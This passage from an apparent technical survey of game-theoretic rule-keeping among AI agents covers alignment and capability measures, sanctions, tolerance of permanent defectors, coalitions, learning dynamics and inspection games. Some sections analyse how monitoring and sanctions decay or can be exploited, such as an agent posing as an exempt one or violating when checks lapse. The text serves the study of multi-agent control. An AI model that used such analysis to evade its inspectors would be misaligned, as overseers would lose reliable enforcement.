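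This can go wrong for the passengers in several ways. A car may take the autobahn when its passenger would rather see the sea, or take the wrong road because it has miscalculated. Two cars that serve their passengers perfectly may still jam the autobahn, either because they cannot coordinate or because each wants the road to itself. Sourbut and colleagues define a measure from 0 to 1 for each source of failure:

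- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. They rescale both sets of payoffs so that only the preferences matter, then measure the distance between them. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.
- Individual capability is how far an agent gets from its worst available reply to its best, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment measures how close the agents' objectives are to the group's total, with more weight on agents that have more at stake. It is 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences.
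- Collective capability is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents manage to close, after allowing for their individual errors. They may do it through contracts, norms, communication or any other means.

The public goods example shows that collective alignment can rise as individual alignment falls. Suppose the payoffs go to four principals, each with its own agent, and are rescaled as in Sourbut and colleagues' experiments, with all 16 outcomes weighted equally. If each agent has exactly the same objective as its principal, individual alignment is 1 but collective alignment is only about 0.06. All the agents withhold, and each principal gets 1. If the agents instead have λ = 0.55, individual alignment falls to about 0.62 and collective alignment rises to 0.56. They all contribute, and each principal gets 1.6. Every principal is better off when all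 four agents are less faithful, although each would gain by replacing only its own agent with a faithful one.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that even if every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and always plays its best reply, the only equilibrium can lose nearly all of the difference between the ideal and the worst payoffs. This can happen in a game with two agents. Suppose each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.01 and its partner gets 0. Each agent gets 0.01 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and their principals lose 99% of what they could have had.

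They also derive an upper bound on the principals' loss. If every agent's objective is on the same scale as its principal's, the average loss is at most

M + E + (1 − C)(W\* − W₀).

M depends on individual misalignment and is zero when each agent shares its principal's preferences. E is the possible loss from agents' individual errors. C is collective capability, W\* is the best average payoff and W₀ is the average payoff in the worst equilibrium. In the public goods example with faithful, error-free agents that cannot coordinate, M, E and C are all zero, and the bound is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, which is exactly what each principal loses. If the agents could close half the gap between W₀ and W\*, the bound would be 0.3.

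The bound has a further term when the scales differ. An agent can rank every outcome exactly as its principal does but express those preferences in larger numbers than the other agents use. If the agents cooperate to maximise the sum of their objectives, they will favour that agent's principal. The result is efficient, meaning no principal could do better without another doing worse, but it may not give the principals the largest total.

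High collective alignment does not guarantee a good outcome either. Sourbut and colleagues prove that it can approach 1 while the loss in the only equilibrium approaches the full range of payoffs. The traveller's dilemma, which Apt and Schäfer also analyse, shows how this can happen. Two agents each name a number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the agent that named it and minus 2 for the other. Both do far better when the numbers are high, so their collective alignment is about 0.92 with the same rescaling. But each gains by naming one less than the other, which drives the numbers down from 100 to 99, then 98, and so on until both name 2, the only equilibrium.

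In the public goods example, a collective alignment of 0.56 was enough for full cooperation, but in the traveller's dilemma 0.92 leads to nearly the worst outcome. Collective alignment averages over all outcomes, while agents act on the small differences between their available choices. The selfishness level captures those differences. In the traveller's dilemma it is 0.5, equivalent to λ = 1/3, because an agent that lowers its claim from 100 to 99 gains 1 and the other agent loses 3.

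Sourbut and colleagues ran simulations on randomly generated games, varying one of the four measures at a time and holding the other three at 0.9. The principals' average payoff rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability in small games, and they attribute this to coordination being easier when there are few outcomes. The bound became less informative in larger games.

### Potential games

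In an exact potential game, agents can have different objectives, but whenever one agent alone changes its action, its gain or loss equals the change in a single function, called the potential, that is the same for every agent. If agents take turns and each moves only when it gains, the potential rises with every move. If the game also has finitely many outcomes, the agents must eventually stop, and they stop at a Nash equilibrium.

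The public goods example is a potential game. According to *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2020), a game qualifies if each payoff is the sum of a part that depends only on the agent's own action and a part that is the same for everyone. In the example, each agent's payoff is what it kept plus a payment from the pool that is the same for all four. Each additional contributor lowers the potential by 0.6, so the potential is highest when nobody contributes.

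Agents can thus all increase the same function while the group's total payoff falls. *Team Stability* (2026) notes that the potential has to match only the payoff of the agent that moves, although the others' payoffs change too. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Decentralized Cooperative Data Exchange using Network Coding* (2014) likewise notes that a potential does not guarantee an efficient equilibrium. Concern for the others changes how the potential responds to contributions. With the objective used above, each additional contributor changes the potential by 1.2λ + ρ − 0.6, so agents contribute under the same condition that keeps the potential from falling as contributions rise. At λ = 1 and ρ = 0, the potential rises and falls exactly with the group's total payoff.

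A potential can also have more than one peak. In the version of the example where each contributor charges each withholder 0.25 without lowering its own payoff, the potential takes the values 0, −0.6, −0.95, −1.05 and −0.9 as the number of contributors goes from zero to four. Universal contribution is a peak, but a lower one than universal withholding. When one agent withholds, the potential is at its lowest point and rises in either direction, so whether the group recovers depends on who adjusts first. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) studies games with potentials of this shape, in which acting becomes more attractive as more of the others act.

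Apt and Schäfer prove that every finite game with a potential has a finite selfishness level, so some amount of concern for the group is always enough to make a best outcome an equilibrium. When agents choose from a continuous range, there can be no such amount. In their version of the tragedy of the commons, each agent takes a share of a resource, and a share of a given size is worth less as the total taken rises. The group does best when the agents together take half of the resource. If four agents each take an eighth and one then takes an extra 0.01, that agent gains 0.00365 and the group loses only 0.0001, so α, the weight each agent puts on the group's payoff, would have to be 36.5 to deter it. The required α grows without limit as the excess shrinks, so no finite α deters every excess.

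An infinite selfishness level may still mean only a small loss for the group. With α = 10, an agent facing three others that take an eighth each would exceed its share by about 0.017, and the group would lose roughly 0.1% of its total. The selfishness level is infinite because the definition requires the group to reach exactly the best outcome. An operator that can tolerate small violations would learn more from the size of the loss at a given α.

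### Known payoffs, and outcomes instead of obedience

All of these measures need numerical payoffs, not just a ranking of outcomes. In the public goods example, raising the return on a contributed unit from 0.35 to 0.45 does not change how any agent ranks its possible results, but the selfishness level falls from 1.63 to 0.69. Apt and Schäfer found no clear way to define their measure from preferences alone. The payoffs must also be comparable between agents, since λ compares one agent's gain with another's loss. Willis and colleagues assume a common currency that every agent values equally, which agents with different owners and tasks may not have.

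Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated self-interest levels by training agents in games too complex to solve analytically. Sourbut and colleagues estimated their four measures from samples of outcomes and payoffs, and found alignment much easier to infer than capability. To judge how well an agent has done, an observer needs to know what else it could have achieved, which agents with fixed abilities may never reveal. Separating individual from collective capability also requires observing the agents alone and together. Even the alignment estimates assume that the observer can see the agents' payoffs as well as the principals', but the operator of a language-model agent usually sees only its behaviour.

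The measures also compare outcomes without accounting for whether agents follow the rule. When each contributed unit returned only 0.2 to each agent, the group did best when everyone withheld, which selfish agents would do anyway. So the selfishness level of that game is 0, the lowest possible value, even though all four agents break the rule.

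## How many divergent agents a group can tolerate

Repetition, sanctions and concern for the group work by making compliance the better choice. They have no effect on an agent that breaks the rule whatever the others do. Such an agent may have learned an objective that ranks the violation above any reward or penalty the group could offer. It may also be faulty, or someone may have planted it deliberately, as researchers do when they put a misaligned language model among cooperative ones. The other agents can only decide whether to keep cooperating without it.

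### The cost of one permanent withholder

Suppose one of the four agents in the public goods example never contributes and the other three always do. Each contributor gets 1.2 per round, and the withholder gets 2.2. A contributor that stops would gain 0.6 at once, as before, but would lose only 0.2 in each later round, because cooperation now yields 1.2 and the fallback payoff is 1. The expected number of later rounds must be at least three for the losses to offset the gain, so the continuation probability δ must be at least 0.75 instead of 0.5.

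If two agents always withheld, the two remaining contributors would each get 0.8. Either could get at least 1 by withholding, so selfish agents will not keep contributing, however patient they are.

More generally, if each contributed unit returns r to every agent and m agents are still willing to contribute, a grim trigger among those m agents works when

δ ≥ (1 − r) / (r(m − 1)).

Since δ is below 1, this requires m to be greater than 1/r. With r = 0.4, at least three agents must contribute, whatever the size of the group.

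| Permanent withholders | Four agents, return 0.4 | Eight agents, return 0.2 | Eight agents, return 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| One | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Two | impossible | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Three | impossible | impossible | 0.38 |

The group in the last column could tolerate up to five withholders. If a larger group instead divides the same total return of 1.6 among its members, more than 62.5% of them must contribute.

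### Punishing every violation or tolerating one

These figures assume that the cooperative agents know about the withholder and have agreed to continue without it. Under the original grim trigger, they would stop cooperating after the first round. Punishing every violation deters selfish agents best, but it lets one divergent agent end cooperation for everyone.

A more tolerant rule is to keep contributing as long as at least three agents contributed in the last round. This works if the group contains a permanent withholder. If it does not, any agent can withhold alone forever and get 2.2 instead of 1.6, which is better for that agent at every value of δ. If two agents withhold in the same round, cooperation ends.

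The group can avoid this by naming the exempt agent. If agent 4 is exempt and everyone stops when agent 1, 2 or 3 withholds, only agent 4 can use the exemption. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes a similar device for groups whose members cannot identify each other. If the agreed plan lets one particular agent defect for a while, any other agent who defects raises the number of defectors from one to two, which the others can detect statistically.

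But the group has to know which agent to exempt. Suppose it exempts any agent that withholds alone in the first round, and everyone stops cooperating if two or more withhold. A selfish agent can then pose as a divergent one. If nobody else withholds, it gets 2.2 instead of 1.6. If a permanent withholder is also in the group, cooperation collapses, and with δ = 0.9 the selfish agent averages 1.08 instead of the 1.2 it would get by cooperating. Since it could gain 0.6 or lose 0.12, posing is worthwhile unless it is at least 83% sure that another agent will withhold.

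*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that monitors behaviour and assesses the type of disobedience before choosing a response. This would help with accidents and misunderstandings, but it is less clear that it would help here, because the system relies on observable outcomes and the impostor's contributions look exactly like the divergent agent's.

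Sanctions aimed at the violator avoid much of this problem. When each contributor charged each withholder 0.35, three agents kept cooperating alongside a fourth that never did. The three did not need to exempt the fourth, and none of them gained by imitating it.

### Coalitions and agents with unknown aims

Computer scientists often design protocols that work even if up to a certain number of participants misbehave. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) combined this approach with game theory's assumption that agents follow their interests. They point out that some users will not respond to incentives as a designer expects, and give file-sharing networks as an example. Sharing brought a user no benefit and some legal risk. Almost 70% of users on one network shared nothing, yet the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Agents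 with unexpected aims can therefore be unusually generous as well as harmful.

They define two properties of a set of strategies:

- It is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k agents can change its strategies in a way that makes any of its members better off.
- It is t-immune if no group of up to t agents can make anyone outside that group worse off, whatever it does.

A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient. Resilience against larger coalitions is harder to achieve, partly because the definition counts a deviation as successful even if only one member gains. Abraham and colleagues chose this strict version because one agent may have hijacked, threatened or paid the others.

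In the public goods example with charges of 0.25, three charges are enough to deter an agent that withholds alone. But if that agent controls a second one, which contributes but does not charge it, it pays only two charges and ends up with 1.7, more than the 1.6 it gets by contributing. Universal contribution is therefore 1-resilient but not 2-resilient.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) explains that resilience does not imply immunity. In an example from its slides, agents get 2 each if they all stay to bargain. If anyone goes home, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition gains by leaving, so staying is resilient to coalitions of any size. But if one irrational agent leaves, every other agent's payoff falls from 2 to 0, so staying is not even 1-immune.

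However, a bad outcome can also be immune. In the public goods game without sanctions, universal withholding is immune to any number of agents behaving unexpectedly, because a contribution only benefits the others. Universal contribution is not 1-immune, since one agent withholding lowers each of the others' payoffs by 0.4.

Abraham and colleagues combine the two ideas in (k, t)-robustness, which requires compliance to remain the best choice for every coalition of up to k agents, whatever up to t other agents do. In the example with charges, at least 4 − k − t agents will sanction a withholder, so each charge must be at least 0.6/(4 − k − t). Against a single selfish agent, the minimum charge is 0.2. An accomplice and a divergent agent each reduce the number of agents certain to sanction by one, so either raises the minimum to 0.3, and both together raise it to 0.6.

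The 2006 formula for robustness limits only what the coalition's members can gain. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) explicitly adds t-immunity. With charges of 0.3, three agents keep contributing alongside one that always withholds. This satisfies the 2006 formula but violates immunity, because each contributor gets 1.2 instead of 1.6. *Gamu Blue* (2024), which presents a tool for checking such equilibria, uses the formula without immunity but claims that it also protects the other players from harm, which the example disproves. Only the weaker condition, the 2006 formula, matters for whether agents keep a rule.

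Strong enforcement can also keep agents contributing when they would be better off without cooperation. With charges of 0.7 and two permanent withholders, each of the two remaining agents gets 0.8 by contributing. If only one of them stopped, it would get 1.4 minus one charge, or 0.7. So both keep contributing, although each would get 1 if nobody did. They could both stop together without being charged, because no contributors would be left to charge them.

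According to *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, a game need not have an equilibrium more robust than a Nash equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues show that secret sharing does have one. Each of n agents holds a share of a secret, and any m shares reveal it. Every agent wants to learn the secret but may prefer that the others don't, so it is tempted to collect their shares and withhold its own.

In their solution, a mediator deals new shares in repeated rounds. The shares encode either the real secret or nothing, and the agents cannot tell which until they pool the shares. If an agent withholds its share in an empty round, the others stop and it never learns the secret. Suppose learning the secret together is worth 1, learning it alone is worth 3 and never learning it is worth 0. An agent then gains by withholding its share only if more than a third of the rounds are real. The agents can also do without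 the mediator by carrying out its calculations jointly.

The simplest version needs neither cryptography nor exact knowledge of the agents' payoffs. It works roughly when k + t < m ≤ n − 2k − 2t, where n is the number of agents, m is the number of shares needed to recover the secret, and the group must tolerate up to k selfish deviators and t agents with unknown aims. For example, seven agents who need three shares can tolerate one selfish deviator and one agent with unknown aims. The extra shares let the honest agents recover the secret even when some of the shares they receive are false.

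### Rules that work despite disobedience

A designer may care more about whether a rule still achieves its purpose when some agents break it than about whether every agent has a reason to comply. *Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) models a group of agents as a set of states and the transitions between them, each caused by a single agent. A normative system is a list of forbidden transitions, and its objective is a statement about how the group should behave. Agents that comply never make the forbidden transitions, but the others still can.

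A coalition is sufficient if the objective holds whenever its members comply, whatever the others do. It is necessary if the objective holds only if all its members comply. The system's resilience is the largest number of agents that can disobey, whoever they are, without defeating the objective.

In their example, four agents share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. Once an agent has everything it needs, the rule requires it to release all of those resources on its next turn. The objective is for every agent to get what it needs again and again.

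Both a and b must comply, because either could hold the printer forever. Their compliance alone is not sufficient, since c and d could keep both scanners, but it is sufficient if either c or d also complies. The system therefore still works if only c or only d disobeys, but its resilience is 0 because it fails if a alone disobeys. If a leaves, compliance by any two of the remaining three agents is sufficient, so the resilience is 1. If all four agents are present but each needs only a PC, the resilience is 2.

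A single number may therefore not show which agents matter. Ågotnes and colleagues also allow conditions such as "at least one sensor works, and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works". No known method calculates resilience quickly for every large system. Checking a particular coalition is easy, though, if the objective must hold however events unfold.

The answer also depends on what the rule is meant to achieve. If the public goods rule is meant to leave every contributor with more than 1, the group can tolerate one withholder. If it is only meant to make the group's total larger than it would be with no contributions, the group can tolerate three, because each contribution adds 0.6 to the total. But this analysis assumes that the complying agents keep contributing. With three withholders, the last contributor gets 0.4, and a selfish agent in that position would stop contributing.

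### Contagious punishment among strangers

In a large group, agents may not know who broke the rule or even recognise an agent they have met before. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that self-interested agents can still cooperate when each knows only its own experience. In the standard model, each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with a randomly chosen partner each round. It cooperates until a partner defects against it, then defects against everyone from then on.

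A single defection spreads through the group and eventually reaches the first defector's later partners. The number of defecting agents roughly doubles in each early round, so more than half of a group of a thousand would be defecting after about ten rounds, and more than half of a group of a million after about twenty. The patience agents need for this threat to deter them therefore rises only slowly with the size of the group.

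The threat can fail because an agent that meets a defector may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread of defection. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, addressed this by making the punishment milder. In one version, a public random signal occasionally restarts cooperation, just often enough that an agent in a fully cooperative group is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Once some of the others are defecting, the agent gains less from cooperating, so it is willing to pass the punishment on. The restarts also limit the damage from a rare accidental defection.

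A permanent defector, however, sets off a new infection after every restart. Ellison recognised that one "crazy" player of this kind would defeat his strategies. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that other strategies also fail in large groups if each agent has the same small, independent chance of being a type that always defects. As the group grows, the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium falls towards that of universal defection, however patient the agents are.

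The proof rests on what a selfish agent would gain by imitating the bad type. If n agents are already bad, the group then behaves as if n + 1 were. In a large group those two numbers are almost equally likely, so the others cannot react much to the change. With an average of 100 bad agents, the imitation changes the probability of any particular range of counts by at most about 4 percentage points. The imitator also gets the higher payoff from defecting in each match. For imitation to bring no gain, selfish agents must already be defecting almost all the time.

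This argument depends on the group not knowing how many bad agents there are. If the group knew that the number was even, an odd count would expose the imitator.

Recognising partners helps if the same pairs meet often. Each agent can then use a separate grim trigger with each partner, and a divergent agent spoils only its own relationships. With δ = 0.99, a pair can expect about eleven meetings in a group of ten but only 0.1 in a group of a thousand. Wolitzky reports that cooperation again fails in every equilibrium in groups where pairs meet this rarely. An agent that observes one partner per round takes too long to keep track of everyone. Gossip can solve this, because a partner can pass on its opinion of every other member in a single meeting. Sugaya and Wolitzky's (2020) working paper *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* also suggests that communities split into smaller groups, although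 they then lose some gains from trade.

*Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that voluntary provision of public goods fails in large populations containing agents who never contribute, even if the group can direct monetary rewards to contributors, but can succeed if the group can penalise non-contributors. The impossibility result applies when the bad type's action secures more than the average payoff. In the four-agent example without charges, a lone permanent withholder gets 2.2 while the others get 1.2. With charges of 0.35 it gets 1.15, so imitating it is no longer attractive.

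### When doubt about other agents helps

Uncertainty can also sustain cooperation. When selfish agents know which round is the last, they defect throughout. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that they can cooperate if there is a small chance that one of the two players can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

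Row is a player that might be committed to tit-for-tat, and Column is its partner. If a selfish Row defects when tit-for-tat would cooperate, it reveals its selfishness and both players defect from then on, so Row gains once and gets nothing further. If Row keeps imitating tit-for-tat, Column has a reason to cooperate, because Row may really be committed to the strategy, in which case many rounds of cooperation would follow. The value of imitating tit-for-tat grows with the number of rounds left, while the gain from defecting stays the same. A selfish Row therefore imitates tit-for-tat until the end is fairly near.

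In a two-agent public goods game where each contributed unit returns 0.8 to each agent, a 10% chance of tit-for-tat is enough to make Row imitate it while more than 42 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the first 957 are then fully cooperative in any equilibrium that the players could not both improve on. With a 1% chance, the limit rises to 402 rounds. Both limits are much shorter than the 3,000 rounds in the four-agent calculation based on Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, where all three of the other agents had to be committed at once. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last longer.

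Even if Column knows that Row is selfish, Row still imitates tit-for-tat if it is unsure whether Column knows, and Column goes along because it benefits too. Andreoni and Miller tested the model with laboratory experiments in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

But only some kinds of doubt can sustain cooperation. Suppose Row might enjoy mutual cooperation, while both players know that Column is selfish. Column will defect in the last round, and so will Row, which enjoys cooperating only when its partner does too. By backward induction, both players then defect in every earlier round as well. If each player might enjoy mutual cooperation, cooperation can last until near the end, but Kreps and colleagues show that defection throughout is also an equilibrium.

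The results of Kreps and colleagues and of Sugaya and Wolitzky both depend on what a selfish agent gains by imitating a committed one. Imitating a reciprocator benefits the agent if its partner remembers what it did and enough rounds remain for the partner to cooperate in return. Imitating a permanent defector benefits the agent in a large anonymous group because the others hardly react. In a small group that can see who contributed, the possibility of a permanent defector weakens incentives much less. If four agents use the grim trigger and each thinks there is a 30% chance that one of the others will never contribute, the δ needed for a selfish agent to contribute in the first round rises only from 0.5 to 0.59. After that round the agents know whether there is a permanent defector, and if there is, the trigger ends their cooperation.

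## Whether rule-keeping survives learning and selection

Learning agents may never reach a cooperative equilibrium, even if one exists, because they start somewhere else and all change at the same time. In one version of the public goods example, each contributor charges each withholder 0.25 without lowering its own payoff. If each of the other three agents contributes with probability x, they charge a withholder 0.75x on average. An agent therefore does better by contributing if 0.75x is more than 0.6, that is, if x is above 0.8. Suppose all four agents start out contributing 90% of the time and gradually shift towards whichever action has the higher payoff. They will end up always contributing. If they start at 70%, they will end up never contributing. Both outcomes are strict equilibria.

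### How the agents learn

Much of the theory concerns a family of algorithms called regularized learning. Its standard example is exponential weights, which Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, describe in roughly these steps:

1. The agent keeps a score for each action and picks an action at random, favouring those with higher scores.
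2. After the round, it adds to each action's score the payoff that action would have earned against what the others did, multiplied by a learning rate.
3. It makes each action's new probability proportional to the exponential of its score, and the process repeats.

An agent that contributes 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 in favour of contributing. If the other three also contribute 90% of the time, contributing yields an average payoff 0.075 higher than not contributing. With a learning rate of 1, this difference multiplies the odds by about 1.08, and the probability of contributing rises to 90.7%. An agent that always played the action with the highest score would jump from one action to another. Regularization makes the agent shift gradually by adding a penalty for concentrating on a single action, and different penalties give different algorithms.

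These algorithms have no regret, meaning that in the long run the agent does at least as well per round as it would have by always taking the single action that was best in hindsight. But Boone and Mertikopoulos discuss a game in which players meet this guarantee forever while using only actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the others do. To predict what agents will do from round to round, we have to look at how the algorithms change their choices over time.

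When the learning steps are very small, exponential weights follow the replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. In the example with charges, the share of contributors changes at the rate

x(1 − x)(0.75x − 0.6).

Here x can be either the probability that each agent contributes or the proportion of contributors in a large population that forms random groups of four. The same equation therefore describes both learning agents and populations in which operators copy the more successful agents.

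### Only strict equilibria attract learners

No learning rule of this kind leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. In *Survival of the strictest*, Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) proved that a Nash equilibrium is stable and attracting for these rules if and only if it is strict. "Stable and attracting" means that agents that start close enough to the equilibrium will stay close and converge to it with a probability as near to 1 as we like.

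The example with charges also has an equilibrium in which every agent contributes exactly 80% of the time. Both actions then have the same expected payoff, so no agent gains by changing. But if the agents contribute slightly more often, contributing has the higher payoff and they move further above 80%. If they contribute slightly less often, they move further below it. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, explain why equilibria in which agents randomize cannot attract idealized learners, which adjust continuously and without noise. If we follow a region of possible starting scores as the agents learn, its shape may change but its volume stays the same, so it cannot shrink onto a point where the agents randomize. With exponential weights, this argument does not rule out strict equilibria, because an action's probability approaches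 1 only as its lead in score grows without limit.

The theorem also makes the earlier comparison of penalties from an outside monitor more precise. With a penalty of exactly 0.6, the scores of the two actions never separate, so learning does not move the agents towards compliance. With a penalty of 0.7, the agents converge to universal contribution as long as they sometimes contribute at the start.

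Giannou and colleagues assume that the game stays the same, that it has finitely many agents and actions, and that every agent uses an algorithm from this family. The agents don't need to know the game or see what payoffs their other actions would have given. An agent that sees only the payoff it received can divide that payoff by the probability of the action it took. The payoff from an action with a probability of 10% then counts tenfold, which makes the action's score right on average. Giannou and colleagues proved that the same equilibria attract learners whether agents see the payoffs of all their actions or only of the one they took.

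The theorem requires that any systematic error in the agents' learning fade away, and that the learning rate shrink fast enough for random errors to average out but slowly enough for learning to continue. For an agent that sees only its own payoffs, a learning rate of 1/n and an exploration probability of 1/√n in round n would satisfy these conditions, but a constant exploration probability would not. The theorem is also local, so an operator cannot use it to determine whether a particular group starts close enough to the good equilibrium.

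Strictness is too demanding for the many rules that leave some details open. Suppose the agents can contribute early or late in the round, with the same payoffs either way. Universal contribution is then no longer strict, because an agent can change its timing without losing anything. Boone and Mertikopoulos extended the theorem to cover such cases. They consider a set of permitted actions for each agent and call the combination of these sets closed under better replies if any agent that steps outside it does worse, whatever permitted actions the agents were using. These combinations attract learners, and no other combinations of this form do. With charges of 0.25, "contribute, early or late" is closed, because an agent that withholds while the others contribute still lowers its payoff. The agents therefore keep contributing, though their timing may change.

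### Sanctions that nobody needs to use

The extension reveals a weakness in rules that the agents enforce themselves. Suppose a contributor can be willing or unwilling to sanction. A willing one reduces each withholder's payoff by 0.35 and loses 0.1 by doing so. When all four agents contribute, nobody has to sanction, so willing and unwilling agents both get 1.6. Universal contribution by willing sanctioners is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not a strict one.

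Allowing both kinds of contributor does not produce a closed combination either, because if all of them are unwilling to sanction, an agent gains 0.6 by withholding. So compliance does not attract learners in this game. Universal withholding does attract them, because a lone contributor would get 0.4 instead of 1, and one willing to sanction would lose another 0.3 by sanctioning the other three.

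While everyone complies, willingness to sanction brings no payoff advantage, so it can drift in either direction. When violations occur, second-order free-riding is more profitable, because an unwilling agent saves 0.1 each time. Suppose each agent withholds by mistake in 1% of rounds. Sanctioning then lowers a willing agent's payoff by an average of only 0.003 per round, but this loss always pushes agents towards unwillingness. With exponential weights and a learning rate of 1, agents that start out 95% likely to sanction fall below 57% after about 900 rounds. Sanctions from the other three agents then reduce a withholder's payoff by less than 0.6 on average, and deliberate violations become profitable. Until that point the agents contribute 99% of the time, so an operator that tracks only contributions gets no warning.

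### Punishing agents that do not punish

One remedy is to sanction agents that fail to sanction. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called such a norm a metanorm and tested it in a 1986 simulation with 20 agents. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt his model in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* and ran it for much longer.

In each round, every agent gets one chance to break the rule. If it does, it gains 3 points and each of the others loses 1. The chance S that any given agent will see the violation varies at random between opportunities, and the potential violator knows S. Each agent has two traits, boldness and vengefulness. It breaks the rule if its boldness is greater than S, and it punishes a violation it sees with a probability equal to its vengefulness. When an agent punishes a violation, it loses 2 points and the violator loses 9. After every four rounds, the most successful agents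 leave two copies each and the least successful leave none, with occasional random mutations.

With punishment alone, the norm nearly always collapsed in the long run. Vengeful agents lost payoff by punishing violators, while everyone shared the benefit, so vengefulness fell and boldness rose. Axelrod then let agents also punish anyone they saw ignoring a violation. The punisher again lost 2 and the punished agent lost 9. The norm became established in all five of his runs, each lasting 100 generations. Galan and Izquierdo ran this version 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was in place in almost every run, as Axelrod had found, but over longer periods it usually collapsed.

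The metanorm makes violations rare and hard to see, which weakens the incentive to punish them. In a fully vengeful population, an agent that ignores a violation saves 2, but each of 18 others has probability S of noticing and taking 9 from it, for an expected loss of 162S. The agent therefore does better by ignoring the violation if S is below about 1.2%. In Galan and Izquierdo's analysis, boldness in such a population settles at 4/169, or about 2.4%, so hardly anyone sees the violations that remain. If boldness falls slightly further, forgiving agents do better than vengeful ones. The same trait controls punishment of violators and of those who ignore violations, so ignoring violations becomes even safer as vengefulness falls.

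Random drift does the same damage when nobody breaks the rule. Every agent then earns the same, and vengefulness can change without affecting anyone's success. By the time violations return, there may be too few vengeful agents to stop them.

Several changes to the model support this explanation:

- A mutation rate ten times lower made the norm collapse sooner, because it allowed longer periods without violations in which vengefulness could drift.
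- Raising the gain from a violation from 3 to 10 made the norm last in almost all runs. Boldness then settled at about 6.5%, so violations were easier to see and agents that ignored them were more likely to be caught. Violations kept the enforcement in use, an effect that later simulations of arbitrary rules also examine.
- Dividing the cost and penalty of the second kind of punishment by ten led to a quick collapse. Galan and Izquierdo considered these values more realistic. With the original ones, an agent could lose up to 3,078 in a round for ignoring violations, although a violation gained only 3.

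The method of selection mattered too. When the program repeatedly picked two agents at random and copied the more successful one, the norm was almost certain to collapse in the long run. Galan and Izquierdo point out that a generation in the model has no fixed length in a real society, so a norm that eventually collapses in the simulation might still last long enough to be useful.

Even the successful runs of Axelrod's model depend on the assumption that one trait governs both punishing rule-breakers and punishing agents that don't punish them. If the two were separate, agents would have a reason to leave the second task to others too, since it also lowers the punisher's score. Galan and Izquierdo thought the norm unlikely to survive in the long run without that link.

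### An inspector with its own incentives

An outside inspector removes the need for agents to sanction each other. The earlier calculation assumed that the inspector detects a fixed proportion of violations, but an inspector that chooses when to check has its own incentives. Suppose a violation raises an agent's payoff by 0.6 and the sanction lowers it by 2. Checking lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.2 and always detects any violation, while a missed violation lowers the inspector's payoff by 1.

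If the inspector checks less than 30% of the time, the agent does best by always violating, so the inspector should always check. If it checks more than 30% of the time, the agent never violates, so the inspector should stop checking. In equilibrium it therefore checks 30% of the time, which makes the agent's expected loss from being caught (0.3 × 2) equal to its gain from violating (0.6). The inspector will vary its choice only if checking and not checking give it the same expected payoff, which requires 20% of actions to be violations.

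| In equilibrium | Sanction 2, check costs 0.2 | Sanction 4, check costs 0.2 | Sanction 2, check costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Violations | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Inspector's average loss | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Doubling the sanction halves the checks and leaves violations at 20%. To reduce violations, an operator has to make checks less burdensome for the inspector or increase the inspector's loss from missed violations.

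The inspector could do better by committing to check slightly more than 30% of the time, whatever the agent did. A selfish agent would then never violate the rule, and the inspector would lose just over 0.06 per round to checking instead of 0.2. A higher sanction would then be useful, because fewer checks would be enough. But the inspector would have to keep making checks that lower its payoff and never find a violation, and an inspector that learns from its payoffs would gradually stop checking.

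If both sides learn, they need not settle at the equilibrium, because it is mixed and so cannot attract them. When violations are rare, the inspector checks less, so violations become more attractive and increase until the inspector checks more and they decline. If both sides follow the replicator dynamics at the same speed, starting with 50% violations and 30% checks, violations swing indefinitely between about 4% and 50%, and checks between about 13% and 52%. Over a full cycle, violations average exactly 20% and checks exactly 30%, which are the equilibrium rates. Yearly averages could therefore match the equilibrium even if the group spent most of the year far from it.

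Flokas and colleagues cite proofs of similar behaviour in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Idealized learners circle a mixed equilibrium at a fixed distance, while learners that update in discrete steps drift away from it. The inspection game is not zero-sum, but its replicator equations produce the same closed cycles.

### Exploration

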